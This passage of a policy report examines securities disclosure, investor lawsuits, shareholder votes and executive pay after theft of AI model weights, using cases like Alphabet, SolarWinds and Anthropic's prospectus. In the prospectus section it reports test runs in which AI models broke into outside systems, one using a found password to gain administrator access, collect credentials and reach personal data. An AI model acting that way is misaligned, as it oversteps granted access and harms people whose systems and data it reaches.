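In April 2026 SIFMA, which represents securities firms, and other trade associations asked the SEC to return to a looser system by reforming both the incident report and the annual section. The associations argue that early reports are often incomplete and expose companies to lawsuits, according to freewritings.law. They say investors would still learn of material incidents through the SEC's other disclosure rules and voluntary reports. Criminals have also tried to exploit the rule. In November 2023, before it took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims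 had failed to report the attack.

As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have changed either requirement. In May it proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, which could lengthen the gaps between routine updates on risk (Morgan Lewis, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers*, 2026).

Repealing Item 1.05 would matter more for stolen weights than for stolen customer data. Every US state requires companies to notify people whose personal data is stolen, so those breaches usually become public anyway. If weights are stolen without any public sign, Item 1.05 is probably the only US rule that could force the developer to tell the public.

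### A theft of weights on the calendar

An imaginary listed developer is worth $400 billion and earns 60% of its revenue from one closed model. On November 9, 2026, a thief copies the model's weights. The thief takes no customer data, and the service keeps running.

- **February 2, 2027 (Tuesday):** An engineer finds an unexplained outgoing transfer in old network logs.
- **February 4:** Investigators confirm that the transfer contained the complete weights. The security chief tells the chief executive and the company's lawyers.
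- **February 8:** The disclosure committee, a group of managers who decide what the company must report, meets to discuss the theft.
- **February 10:** The company decides that the theft is material.
- **February 17:** The Form 8-K is due. The weekend and Presidents' Day do not count as business days.

Investors would learn of the theft 100 days after it happened and 15 days after staff saw the first sign of it. If the attorney general granted every extension, they might have to wait until June 17.

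The hardest step is the decision on February 10. When the harm from an event is uncertain, US judges weigh both its probability and its size. Suppose managers see a 10% chance that a rival will use the stolen model to undercut their prices, which would take $40 billion off the company's value. The expected loss is $4 billion, or 1% of what the company is worth. But SEC staff have long warned companies not to rely on a percentage alone. Companies also have to consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and ability to compete.

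The theft looks material, because the developer depends on one model that customers can get only from it. An investor would surely want to know that a competitor or a foreign government might now have a copy, and the F5 case suggests that other investors would agree. The managers could respond that revenue has not fallen, that the thief may never use the model commercially, and that a better one will replace it within a year. Microsoft took a similar view in March 2024, when it said that Russian state hackers had reached some of its source code but that the incident had not materially affected its operations. Microsoft, however, sells hundreds of products. The theft would not look material if the model were old or if the company were about to publish its weights.

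Harm to the public from a stolen model would affect what a company must tell investors only to the extent that lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers reduced the value of its shares.

### Fraud and prospectus liability

The SEC can penalize a company that misses the Form 8-K deadline, but an exemption in the SEC's rule prevents investors from suing for fraud over the missed deadline alone. Investors' suits usually depend on something the company said.

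Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud. The rule covers false statements and half-truths, which mislead by leaving out an important fact. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the rule's ban on misleading statements to sue over pure silence. A developer that kept quiet about a theft might therefore escape a fraud suit, but one that knew of the theft and told investors its weights were secure probably would not.

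A company faces stricter liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 when it holds an initial public offering (IPO). It must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, for the shares it sells. Section 11 lets buyers of those shares sue if the statement was materially wrong or incomplete when it took effect.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales covered | Any purchase or sale of shares, public or private | Shares sold under a registration statement |
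| Must investors prove intent? | Yes, or at least recklessness | No |
| Who can be liable | Whoever made the misleading statement, and sometimes those who control them | The company, all its directors, the officers who signed and the underwriters |
| Directors' main defense | They did not know the statement was misleading | They investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe the statement |

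A majority of the board must sign the registration statement, but directors who do not sign are liable too. An exculpation clause does not protect them, because it covers duties under Delaware law and liability under Section 11 is federal. Directors who approved a prospectus without asking whether anyone had broken into the company would have trouble showing that they had made a reasonable investigation.

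Investors' claims can run to billions of dollars. Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81.3 billion, and its registration statement took effect on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). If news of an earlier, undisclosed theft pushed the price down to $78, buyers who still held all those shares could claim up to $4.9 billion. Insurers and the company usually pay such claims, but in 2005 twelve former directors of WorldCom, a telephone company that had falsified its accounts, paid almost $25 million of their own money to settle investors' claims.

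Rule 10b-5 applies even before a company goes public, including to private funding rounds and to employees' sales of their shares. In 2018 the SEC used it against Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million. OpenAI employees reportedly sold shares in early 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion or more, months before the public learned of the 2023 intrusion. What OpenAI told the buyers is not public, and no buyer is known to have sued. A private buyer who sued would have to prove that they relied on a misleading statement, whereas judges usually presume this for people who buy on an exchange.

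Directors and employees who know about an undisclosed breach cannot legally trade on that knowledge. In 2019 a judge sentenced a former Equifax executive to four months in prison for selling his shares before the company announced its breach.

### Alphabet and the risk that had already happened

In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw in Google+, its social network. For about three years the flaw had let outside apps see information that users had marked private. Google fixed it, found no sign that anyone had misused the data, and told nobody outside the company. Its legal and policy staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would probably bring immediate interest from regulators, who were then scrutinizing Facebook over Cambridge Analytica.

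In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet stated that its risk factors, the list of what could hurt its business, had not materially changed. Those risk factors included a warning that privacy and security problems could damage its reputation. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw and the memo that October. Alphabet's share price fell, and investors led by the State of Rhode Island sued.

A trial judge dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, revived most of it in 2021. It held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has, and that fixing the flaw did not make it immaterial. Alphabet settled in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing.

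The decision matters for AI developers because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered. The decision also suggests that investors can have a valid claim even when nothing was stolen. A board that learns of a serious security weakness should therefore ask its lawyers whether the company's published warnings still describe that weakness as only a possibility.

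### SEC v. SolarWinds

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, on October 30, 2023, almost three years after the company disclosed that hackers had tampered with its software. No director was a defendant. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had advertised strong passwords and careful limits on access while its staff were describing serious weaknesses. It also challenged the company's internal controls, its risk factors and its first Form 8-K about the attack.

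Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He found that the risk factors gave investors enough warning. The company had written its Form 8-K within days of learning about the attack, and he thought the SEC was judging it with hindsight. He also rejected the argument that a law on internal accounting controls covers cybersecurity in general. The surviving claim concerned a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds had written for customers but posted on its website, where investors could read it too. By the same reasoning, a developer's safety framework could be the basis of a securities fraud case.

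The parties agreed in principle to settle in July 2025. On November 20 the SEC dropped the case for good, with no penalty for SolarWinds or Brown, so the website claim never went to trial. The SEC said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

The SEC did collect smaller penalties from other companies that the same hackers had attacked. In October 2024 Unisys agreed to pay $4 million for describing the risk of intrusions as hypothetical when it knew of two. Mimecast, an email security company, paid $990,000, partly for failing to disclose what kind of source code the hackers had taken. The Mimecast case is probably the SEC's closest precedent for stolen weights, but the agency may not act the same way now. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented from both settlements and were still on the commission in May 2026, when Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Enhancements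 to Registered Offering Framework and Reporting Requirements* (2026) cited their statements on proposals to lighten reporting. For now, developers probably face more risk from private investors than from the SEC.

### The prospectuses of Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, on October 26, 2026. The prospectus warned that hackers could obtain proprietary data, including information about the company's models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The possible culprits included foreign states and Anthropic's own staff. The prospectus also warned that someone might get a job at the company under a false identity and that outsiders might pressure employees to share secrets.

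The most concrete disclosure about weights concerned a training delay, apparently the one a spokesperson later described. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the training to strengthen its defenses against theft of weights and intellectual property. Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue and help competitors. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* adds that Anthropic said it might stop work again if its security fell behind its models' abilities. A company that delayed training to prevent a theft, despite those risks to its business, would find it hard to argue later that a theft was immaterial.

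Anthropic also described how four of its models got into outside computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model used a password it found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic had already published accounts of similar intrusions, so Hindustan Times seems to be at least partly wrong in calling these incidents previously undisclosed. However, Section 11 applies to a prospectus and not to a blog post.

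The Cathedral intrusion is a harder case. Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had known about it for weeks when it filed the prospectus, and that the news broke only hours after the filing. News stories about the filing's risk factors do not mention Cathedral, and National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) describes the November 2 amendment as mainly filling in financial figures. These accounts suggest but do not prove that Anthropic left the intrusion out.

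If it did, an investor could cite the Alphabet decision, since Anthropic warned that outsiders might reach its data when some had just done so. But the claim looks weak because the researchers never reached the weights and, more importantly, because the press had covered the story about three weeks before the registration statement took effect, so buyers in the offering could take it into account.

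Investors who read only the prospectus may still have underestimated the danger. The news accounts present theft by a foreign state as a possibility. In August, Anthropic had said more bluntly that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. The SEC does not correct such differences. The cover of the prospectus states that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate or adequate.

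Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus for risk factors, while SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This difference is poor evidence that Anthropic was more candid, because much of SpaceX's business is rockets and satellites, and a long list of warnings can protect a company from lawsuits without telling investors much. A better comparison would be how each company described thefts it already knew about, such as the copying of source code that xAI alleged in its suit against Xuechen Li.

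### When nobody has noticed the theft

A developer that does not know its weights have been stolen has nothing to report. The four-business-day deadline for disclosure does not start, and the developer can truthfully say it knows of no theft. Disclosure rules, like the penalties in AI laws, may discourage managers from looking closely for breaches.

Securities law requires listed companies to have procedures for getting important information to the people who write their public reports. In 2021 the insurer First American paid the SEC a penalty of about $490,000 because its executives had made public statements about a flaw that exposed customers' documents, unaware that security staff had found the flaw months earlier. OpenAI's handling of the early warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion would have raised similar questions if the company had been listed.

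The other limit applies to opinions. In a 2015 case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. Suppose a developer writes that it believes its weights are secure, but it keeps network logs for only 30 days and has never tested whether staff would notice a large transfer. An investor could argue that the company had no reasonable basis for its belief.

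Neither limit helps with a capable thief who evades good monitoring, but investors can at least ask how likely the company is to notice a theft. A developer could tell them how long it keeps records of outgoing data, what share of its weight servers it monitors, and whether outsiders tested its detection in the past year. Disclosing these facts would give an attacker little help if detection were strong, and if it were weak, the board would have a reason to fix it before the next annual report.

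## Votes, pay cuts and dismissals after a breach

Investors who learn of a security failure can vote as well as sue, and the board can dismiss executives or cut their pay. After the best-known breaches, however, directors kept their seats, and those who lost jobs or pay were mostly executives.

### Votes against directors

Most board elections have one candidate per seat, so unhappy shareholders can only vote against a director or withhold their vote. At most of the largest American companies, a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, but the other directors can refuse the offer. According to Diligent's *Investors see red as boards cling to zombie directors*, 1,347 companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, require a majority. At most of the rest, an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote.

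The first big test came at the retailer Target, where thieves stole payment card and personal details of tens of millions of customers in late 2013. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a proxy adviser (a firm that advises investors on how to vote), opposed seven of the ten directors up for election. All seven sat on the audit committee, the corporate responsibility committee or both. ISS wrote that these committees' failure to ensure the risk was properly managed had "set the stage for the data breach", according to MPR News' *Advisor* (2014).

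Shareholders re-elected all ten Target directors on June 11, 2014. At least 19% of votes went against each of the seven, according to the Associated Press story *Target's final tally shows dissent against board* in the Washington Examiner. A proposal for an independent chair drew much more support than the campaign against the directors, with 45.8% in favor, according to CBS News' *Target's Final Tally Shows Dissent Against Board*. Many investors apparently wanted a stronger check on management but did not want to remove most of the board at once, a month after the company lost its chief executive.

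In *Target's Directors Re-Elected Despite ISS Recommendation* (2014), the law firm Jones Day accused ISS of making "troubling presumptions" about accountability and of confusing the board's role in overseeing risk. The criticism has some merit, because a company's defenses can fail even when its directors have asked enough questions, and ISS had little inside information about what Target's directors had asked.

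Equifax, the credit bureau, announced its breach in September 2017. At the next annual meeting, three directors, including the chair, Mark Feidler, kept their seats despite having between 31% and 36% of votes against them. A year earlier, none of the three had more than 1.4% against, and the average for large American companies was 3.1%, according to Gizmodo's *Equifax Board Members Keep Their Jobs Despite Data Breach*.

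A protest vote can still hurt a director later. CFA Institute (2020), summarizing research on elections without rival candidates, reports that directors who face more dissent are more likely to leave the board. Those in leadership positions are less likely to leave, but more likely to lose the position or a seat on an important committee. After a large vote against the chair of its audit committee, a company might therefore replace the chair but keep them on the board.

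### What proxy advisers and large funds look for

Neither of the two main proxy advisers automatically opposes directors after a breach. ISS's US policy allows it to oppose directors for serious failures of risk oversight in extraordinary circumstances, and it used this kind of judgment at Target. The next edition of the policy applies from February 1, 2027 (Duman, 2026, *ISS 2027 Benchmark Policy Updates and the SEC Voting Data Order*).

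Its rival Glass Lewis has a more specific rule. If a cyberattack has materially affected a company, Glass Lewis may oppose the appropriate directors when it finds their oversight, response or disclosure insufficient, according to National Law Review. Since 2025 it has had a similar rule for cases where poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. That rule might not cover a model theft that harmed the public but cost the company little.

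In *Board Oversight of Cybersecurity Incidents*, Wendt and Clements (2025) explain how they and their colleagues at Glass Lewis applied the cyber rule to the casino company MGM Resorts. In 2023 hackers took an employee's details from LinkedIn, impersonated that person and asked for help logging in. MGM lost about $100 million in revenue. Its supplier Okta had warned it beforehand that hackers were using such tricks. Glass Lewis still supported MGM's audit committee. The company had told shareholders promptly, refused to pay a ransom and rebuilt its systems within days. Its annual report also described frequent audits, recognized security standards and its security chief's qualifications.

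This approach is fairer to directors than assuming that every breach is their fault, but it would work badly for a theft of model weights. Glass Lewis gave MGM credit for recovering quickly, whereas a developer cannot undo the theft of a model. Investors also learn little from published standards and qualifications about whether a thief could reach the weights, and would learn more from the results of a test attack.

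Both advisers' influence may be weakening, or at least becoming harder to predict. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that ISS's advice was still associated with sharp differences in votes in 2026, although directors in general kept strong support. But Paul Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* reports that from 2027 Glass Lewis will replace its single recommendation for each company with four, meant for active owners, investors who usually side with management, investors who focus on governance, and investors who focus on sustainability. After a breach, Glass Lewis could advise one client to oppose the audit committee and another to support it.

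Fund managers such as BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast the most votes and have their own voting policies, which tend to be general. Vanguard's, for example, has allowed for votes against directors who failed to oversee a material risk, but has had no specific test for breaches. Large funds often prefer to complain privately, because a board will listen to a holder of 7% of its shares and a public fight could lower the price of shares the fund cannot easily sell.

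Private pressure has become riskier for funds. An investor with more than 5% of a company must file a long disclosure form if it tries to influence control, and a short one if it is passive. In February 2025, SEC staff indicated that a fund could lose the right to the short form if it tells managers that its vote for directors depends on their doing what it asks. EIN Presswire's *ISS Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Changes* notes that this guidance may make talks between companies and shareholders harder. A fund can still ask how a developer protects its weights, but it has to be more careful about linking its vote to the answer. Because these talks are private, outsiders can't tell how often they work.

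### Shareholder proposals

Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has held as little as $2,000 of stock for three years can put a proposal on the company's ballot. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore even one that wins. Only about 7% of the proposals voted on in 2026 got a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Sponsors often withdraw a proposal after the company offers a compromise, so the count of winning votes understates what proposals achieve.

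No shareholder proposal on AI at Alphabet, Meta or Amazon has come close to passing in the past two years. Most of the results below are from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), and the result for the failed 2025 Amazon proposal is from GeekWire.

| Company | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee officially responsible for AI | 3.7% in 2026 |
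| Alphabet | Report on risks from improper use of outside data in AI | 12.4% in 2025, 12.3% in 2026 |
| Meta | Report on the same data risks | 9.9% in 2025, 10.2% in 2026 |
| Amazon | Strengthen board oversight of AI's human rights risks | Failed in 2025 |
| Amazon | Create a worker-oriented advisory council on AI | 0.001% in 2026 |
| Amazon | Report on how AI and data centers affect climate targets | 20.1% in 2025, 18.4% in 2026 |

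Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, so the percentages there understate other investors' support. But average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Microsoft has no controlling founder, yet all six shareholder proposals put to a vote there in December 2025 failed, according to Microsoft (2025).

Of these proposals, the one at Alphabet comes closest to addressing who on the board answers for AI. Its supporters argued that writing AI oversight into a committee's charter would make harm less likely and cheaper to remedy, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page in a database for responsible investors. Glass Lewis suggests that investors may have worried about overloading the audit committee. That is a sensible reason to vote no, so the 3.7%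 figure does not measure how many shareholders care about AI oversight. None of these proposals covered how the company protects its model weights.

Such a proposal may soon be harder to bring. SEC staff used to advise companies on whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot. They stopped answering most requests in November 2025 and all of them on August 14, 2026, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). Companies can now decide for themselves, at the risk that the sponsor sues.

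The results so far are mixed. By mid-June, 66% of known proposals had reached the ballot, up from 59% a year earlier, according to IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026). But shareholders submitted fewer proposals, about 789 compared with 951. None of the seven proposals that Amazon tried to exclude in 2026 went to a vote, compared with four of twelve in 2025. More sponsors have gone to court. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) reports five lawsuits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years.

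On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. It argued that Congress had never given it the authority to regulate a matter of state law, and that shareholder proposals cost companies a lot and seldom win. Without the rule, shareholders would depend on state law and each company's bylaws. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains that many bylaws let a shareholder raise a proposal at the meeting but do not require the company to print it on the ballot. A sponsor might therefore have to pay for its own campaign. The plan was still a proposal in late November, and A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) predicts litigation if the SEC adopts it.

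A pension fund that wanted a developer to report on how it secures its model weights could still ask privately or vote against directors, but it would lose the cheapest way to put that request to every shareholder.

### Who loses a job

Equifax replaced its chief information officer and chief security officer eight days after it announced the breach. Its chief executive, Richard Smith, retired less than two weeks later. Target's chief information officer left after its breach. The company removed its chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, in May 2014, when it was also struggling with a failed expansion into Canada. The head of Coupang's Korean business left within weeks of the company disclosing its 2025 breach, and Coupang's directors now face shareholder suits.

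Famous cases can mislead, because a breach becomes famous partly when it ends careers. Several studies have looked at larger groups of companies:

| Study | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Banker and Feng | 348 companies, 2008 to 2016 | Technology chiefs 72% likelier to lose their jobs after breaches caused by weak systems |
| Kamiya and colleagues | 188 attacks on 144 listed companies, 2005 to 2014 | No significant rise in chief executives' departures; bonuses a smaller share of their pay |
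| Warwick Business School | 41 listed US companies with breaches | Chief executives no likelier to lose their jobs; pay tended to rise over five years |
| Ding and colleagues | 583 company-years with severe environmental or social failures, 2008 to 2020 | Outside directors 2.6 percentage points likelier to leave within two years |

Banker and Feng (2019), in *The impact of information security breach incidents on CIO turnover*, sorted breaches by cause and excluded departures through retirement, death, promotion or merger. They found that technology chiefs were 72% more likely to lose their jobs after breaches caused by system failures, which would raise a 10% chance to about 17%. They found no such increase after fraud by insiders or after human error, such as losing a laptop. Chief executives were more likely to leave after both system failures and human error, while finance chiefs were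 no more likely to leave after any type of breach. Boards seem to punish executives for what they directly control. If that pattern held at an AI developer, a technology chief would be more likely to lose the job after a hack than after an employee with authorized access stole the weights.

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, compared attacked companies with similar ones that had not been attacked. Their result on chief executives conflicts with Banker and Feng's. They studied only attacks by outsiders and had pay data for 88 company-years, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. The Warwick sample, described in CIO's *Firms pay CEOs more, shareholders less in wake of data breach*, is smaller still. It seems fairly well established that technology chiefs are at risk after some breaches, but there is too little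 evidence to settle whether chief executives are too.

*Director Reputation Effects of Environmental and Social Failures* (Ding, Ertimur and colleagues, 2023), the best large study of consequences for directors, examused severe incidents that harmed the environment or people other than shareholders. It is not about breaches, but these incidents are a reasonable comparison for a stolen model that harms the public. An outside director normally had a 16.2% chance of leaving within two years, and a failure raised that chance by about a sixth. Departures rose more when the failure concerned something financially important in the company's industry, but not when funds that advertise social responsibility held more shares. Members of the committee responsible for such matters were no more likely to leave than other directors.

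Directors who left after a failure also tended to lose seats on other boards, and any new seats were less prestigious. This penalty reaches even directors whom insurance protects from paying damages. But its size seems to depend on how much money shareholders lose, so it would deter carelessness least when most of the harm fell on outsiders.

Ding and colleagues found that the failures added less than 1% to votes against directors, far below the 20% that researchers think it takes to make a board act. *Governing Through Votes*, by Masulis, Deng and Fong, reports that directors faced 9.8% more negative votes after major incidents. The studies disagree if that figure means 9.8 percentage points, but their results may be close if it is a relative increase, which would raise a 5% vote against a director by only half a percentage point. Both increases are much smaller than the votes against directors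 at Target and Equifax, where an adviser or investors had singled out particular directors.

Dismissing someone does not fix the weakness the thief used. Banker and Feng warned in LSE Business Review that a firing may be only a symbolic effort to please investors, and that frequent changes at the top carry their own risks. The person dismissed may also have asked for more security funding and been refused. Before dismissing anyone, a board should check who knew about the weakness and who refused to have it fixed. It also has to avoid giving staff the impression that reporting a breach will end their careers.

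At AI developers, no director or senior executive is publicly known to have lost a post over the security failures from 2023 to 2026.

### Cutting pay and taking it back

A pay cut lets a board penalize an executive without dismissing them. After its breaches, Yahoo withheld Marissa Mayer's bonus for 2016, and she gave up her stock award for 2017. Yahoo's top lawyer resigned without severance. In 2025 the airline Qantas cut its executives' annual bonuses by 15 percentage points after hackers took data on 5.7 million customers. The cut cost its chief executive 250,000 Australian dollars.

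Across companies, cyberattacks have a small effect on chief executives' pay. Kamiya and colleagues found that bonuses fell by 5 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay over the three years after an attack, but total pay did not change significantly. Boards also replaced some stock options with restricted stock. Options encourage risk-taking because they gain a lot if the share price soars but cannot fall below zero, while restricted stock loses value along with the shares. The boards seem to have been trying to make their chief executives more cautious, which may matter more than a fine.

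Taking back money already paid, known as a clawback, is harder. Since late 2023, stock exchange rules have required listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on financial results the companies later had to correct. A theft of weights would not normally require a correction to past results, so these rules would not apply. A board that wants to recover pay after a security failure needs its own policy, agreed before it awards the pay. It could instead hold back part of each bonus for several years, which is simpler because the company still has the money.

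### Microsoft's experiment

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a corporate culture that put speed to market and new features ahead of security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Chief executive Satya Nadella responded with a memo to staff titled *Prioritizing security above all else*, and the company announced that senior executives' pay would depend partly on security.

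Microsoft told Congress that a third of the individual part of each senior executive's bonus would depend on security, and the individual part is only one piece of the bonus. TechRadar's *Microsoft is tying executive pay to security performance* greatly overstated the plan in its headline, which suggested that a hack would mean no bonuses for anyone.

| Fiscal year, ending in June | Nadella's cash bonus | Nadella's total pay |
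|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $6.4 million | $48.5 million |
| 2024 | $5.2 million, after he asked for a reduction | About $79 million |
| 2025, the first year with a security measure | $9.56 million | More than $96 million |

GeekWire's *Satya Nadella's pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025) is the source for the 2025 figures. Microsoft's board scored Nadella's operational performance, which covered more than security, at about 152% of target. In both years, the rising share price and the stock awards that went with it affected his pay far more than anything the board did to his bonus. Losing his entire 2025 bonus would have cut his pay by about a tenth.

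Microsoft's plan may still have changed what managers did, since it applied to the whole senior team and made security part of every executive's review, but this is difficult to tell from outside. In July 2025, weeks after the end of the fiscal year the board was measuring, hackers got into hundreds of organizations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that had existed during that year.

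### Whether pay should depend on security

*Incentive Compensation and Cybersecurity* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), by pay consultants at Willis Towers Watson, discusses whether boards should "pay employees for non-events or penalize for the inevitable". Paying for non-events is a particular problem with model weights, because a board can't tell a year with an undetected theft from a year without one.

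A bonus that depends on avoiding a confirmed theft can discourage a chief executive from buying better monitoring. Suppose the executive loses a $2 million bonus if the company confirms a theft of weights during the year. The chance of a theft is 10%, and the company's monitoring would catch 30% of thefts in time to affect the bonus, so the executive's expected loss is $60,000 (10% × 30% × $2 million). Better monitoring that caught 90% would raise the expected loss to $180,000. Even if it also prevented half of all thefts, the expected loss would be $90,000. It would have to prevent two-thirds of thefts for the executive to break even, though an honest executive might buy it anyway.

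Other targets are easy to game:

- If pay depends on the number of flaws repaired, staff can fix a hundred trivial ones and leave the hard one alone.
- If it depends on the number of serious incidents, somebody has to decide what is serious, and that person may report to an executive whose bonus is at stake.
- If it depends on passing a test attack, managers can hire gentle testers or keep the weight servers out of the test.

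Executives who are paid mostly in stock may need no special security target if a breach lowers the share price. A study of US companies from 2022 to 2024, published by Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that share prices lagged by as much as 4.9% about a year after a reported incident. But Kamiya and colleagues found a significant fall only when attackers took consumers' financial information. Stock pay would therefore give executives only a weak reason to protect weights if investors did not react to the theft, and no reason to worry about a theft that stayed secret.

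The best argument for a separate security target is that the rest of an executive's pay rewards growth and fast releases, so a security chief who asks for a delay is asking colleagues to give up money. In 2018 the investment firm Trillium and New York State's pension fund asked Verizon to consider tying executives' pay to cybersecurity, which they called as important as earnings, but the proposal failed, according to Leader's Edge (2018). Equifax later made security part of its annual bonus goals for executives and other employees eligible for a bonus, according to KnowBe4's *Organizations Tie Executive Pay to Cybersecurity Performance*.

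A developer could avoid the worst faults by tying pay to things it can measure even if no one tries to steal the weights. The board's committee could hire and brief outside testers to try to copy the weights several times a year, and pay could depend on how quickly staff noticed. An executive who finds a real theft and reports it promptly should lose no pay, while one who hides a theft should lose the whole bonus, including amounts held back from earlier years. Managers would still learn to do well on the test, but weights are at least harder to steal from a company that reliably catches skilled testers.

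## Privately held developers: investors' contracts and OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's board does not yet face the public reports, share price and open votes that put pressure on the board of a listed company. OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a listing in June 2026, but in September Altman called this an "ill-advised moment to go public", as Garfinkle reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has told staff to expect a listing in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Until OpenAI lists, its investors depend mainly on contracts, and the public depends partly on promises it made to two state attorneys general.

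### What private investors lose and what they can negotiate

A private company files no annual reports or Form 8-Ks, so a theft of its weights could stay secret unless some other law required disclosure. Its shares get a new price only when it raises money or lets employees sell. Shareholders may still vote, but outsiders don't see the results, and the largest holders have often agreed in advance who fills which board seat.

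The share price of a listed backer can give outsiders a faint signal about a private developer. SoftBank, whose investment in OpenAI was due to reach about $65 billion by October, lost 13% of its value in one day in mid-2026 on reports that OpenAI might delay its listing, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026). The theft of a model might have a similar effect, but only if it became public.

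Private investors negotiate contractual rights in place of these protections. The table shows what their contracts usually contain, though the terms vary and few are public.

| Right | What the investor usually gets | Could it force better security? |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | A vote, and the same papers as other directors | Yes, if enough other directors agree |
| Observer | A place at board meetings without a vote | Only by asking questions, and the board can ask an observer to leave |
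| Information rights | Financial statements, a budget and sometimes visits | Seldom, because the company can usually withhold trade secrets |
| Veto rights | Power to block a sale, new classes of shares or changes to the charter | Rarely, because the list seldom includes security |
| Conditions on new money | Whatever the investor can obtain before paying | Yes |

A condition on new money is the most powerful of investors' contractual tools because the investor does not need anyone else's vote to use it. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured that October. It had other reasons to do so, but the risk of losing $20 billion in investment must have helped. An investor could similarly hold back part of its money until hired testers had tried and failed to copy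 the model weights.

A less demanding request is for the company to state in writing that it knows of no theft of its weights and no serious intrusion. An honest company can do this with little effort, and a false statement would give the investor good grounds to sue. But the statement covers only what the company knows, and the investor loses most of its leverage once it has paid.

### Why investors may not ask

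An investor that makes demands may lose its place in the funding round. Suppose a fund can buy $100 million of shares in a developer worth $500 billion and expects to gain 20%, or $20 million. It would like the developer to pay for a serious test attack on its weights, but thinks there is a 10% chance that asking would lead the developer to sell the shares to someone else. Asking would therefore cost the fund an expected $2 million.

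Now suppose the test would lead to repairs that cut the chance of a theft from 10% to 5%, and a theft would reduce the company's value by $50 billion. The test is worth $2.5 billion to all the owners combined. The fund owns only 0.02% of the company, so its share of the benefit is $500,000, and it doesn't ask for the test. An investor with 10% of the company would gain $250 million from the same test and ought to ask. But if every small investor leaves the request to a large one, the large investor's other interests could strongly affect whether anyone asks.

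Investors have accepted weak oversight in the past to get a stake in a popular company. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX raised nearly $2 billion from well-known funds without giving them seats on its board, and collapsed in 2022. John Ray, who took over as chief executive, found that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. Scrutiny before investing did not protect Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, which examined FTX for about eight months and still lost $275 million.

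Popular AI developers have also been able to make demands of their investors. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly asked participants in a funding round not to back several of its rivals. Financial Express reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. A company that can raise so much has little need to accept an unwelcome condition from any one fund, although it would find it hard to refuse a fund that supplied a quarter of the money.

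### Investors that also host the models

Some of the largest investors in AI developers also rent them computers and sell their models. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the agreement the two companies reached at that time gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and committed OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supply it with computing.

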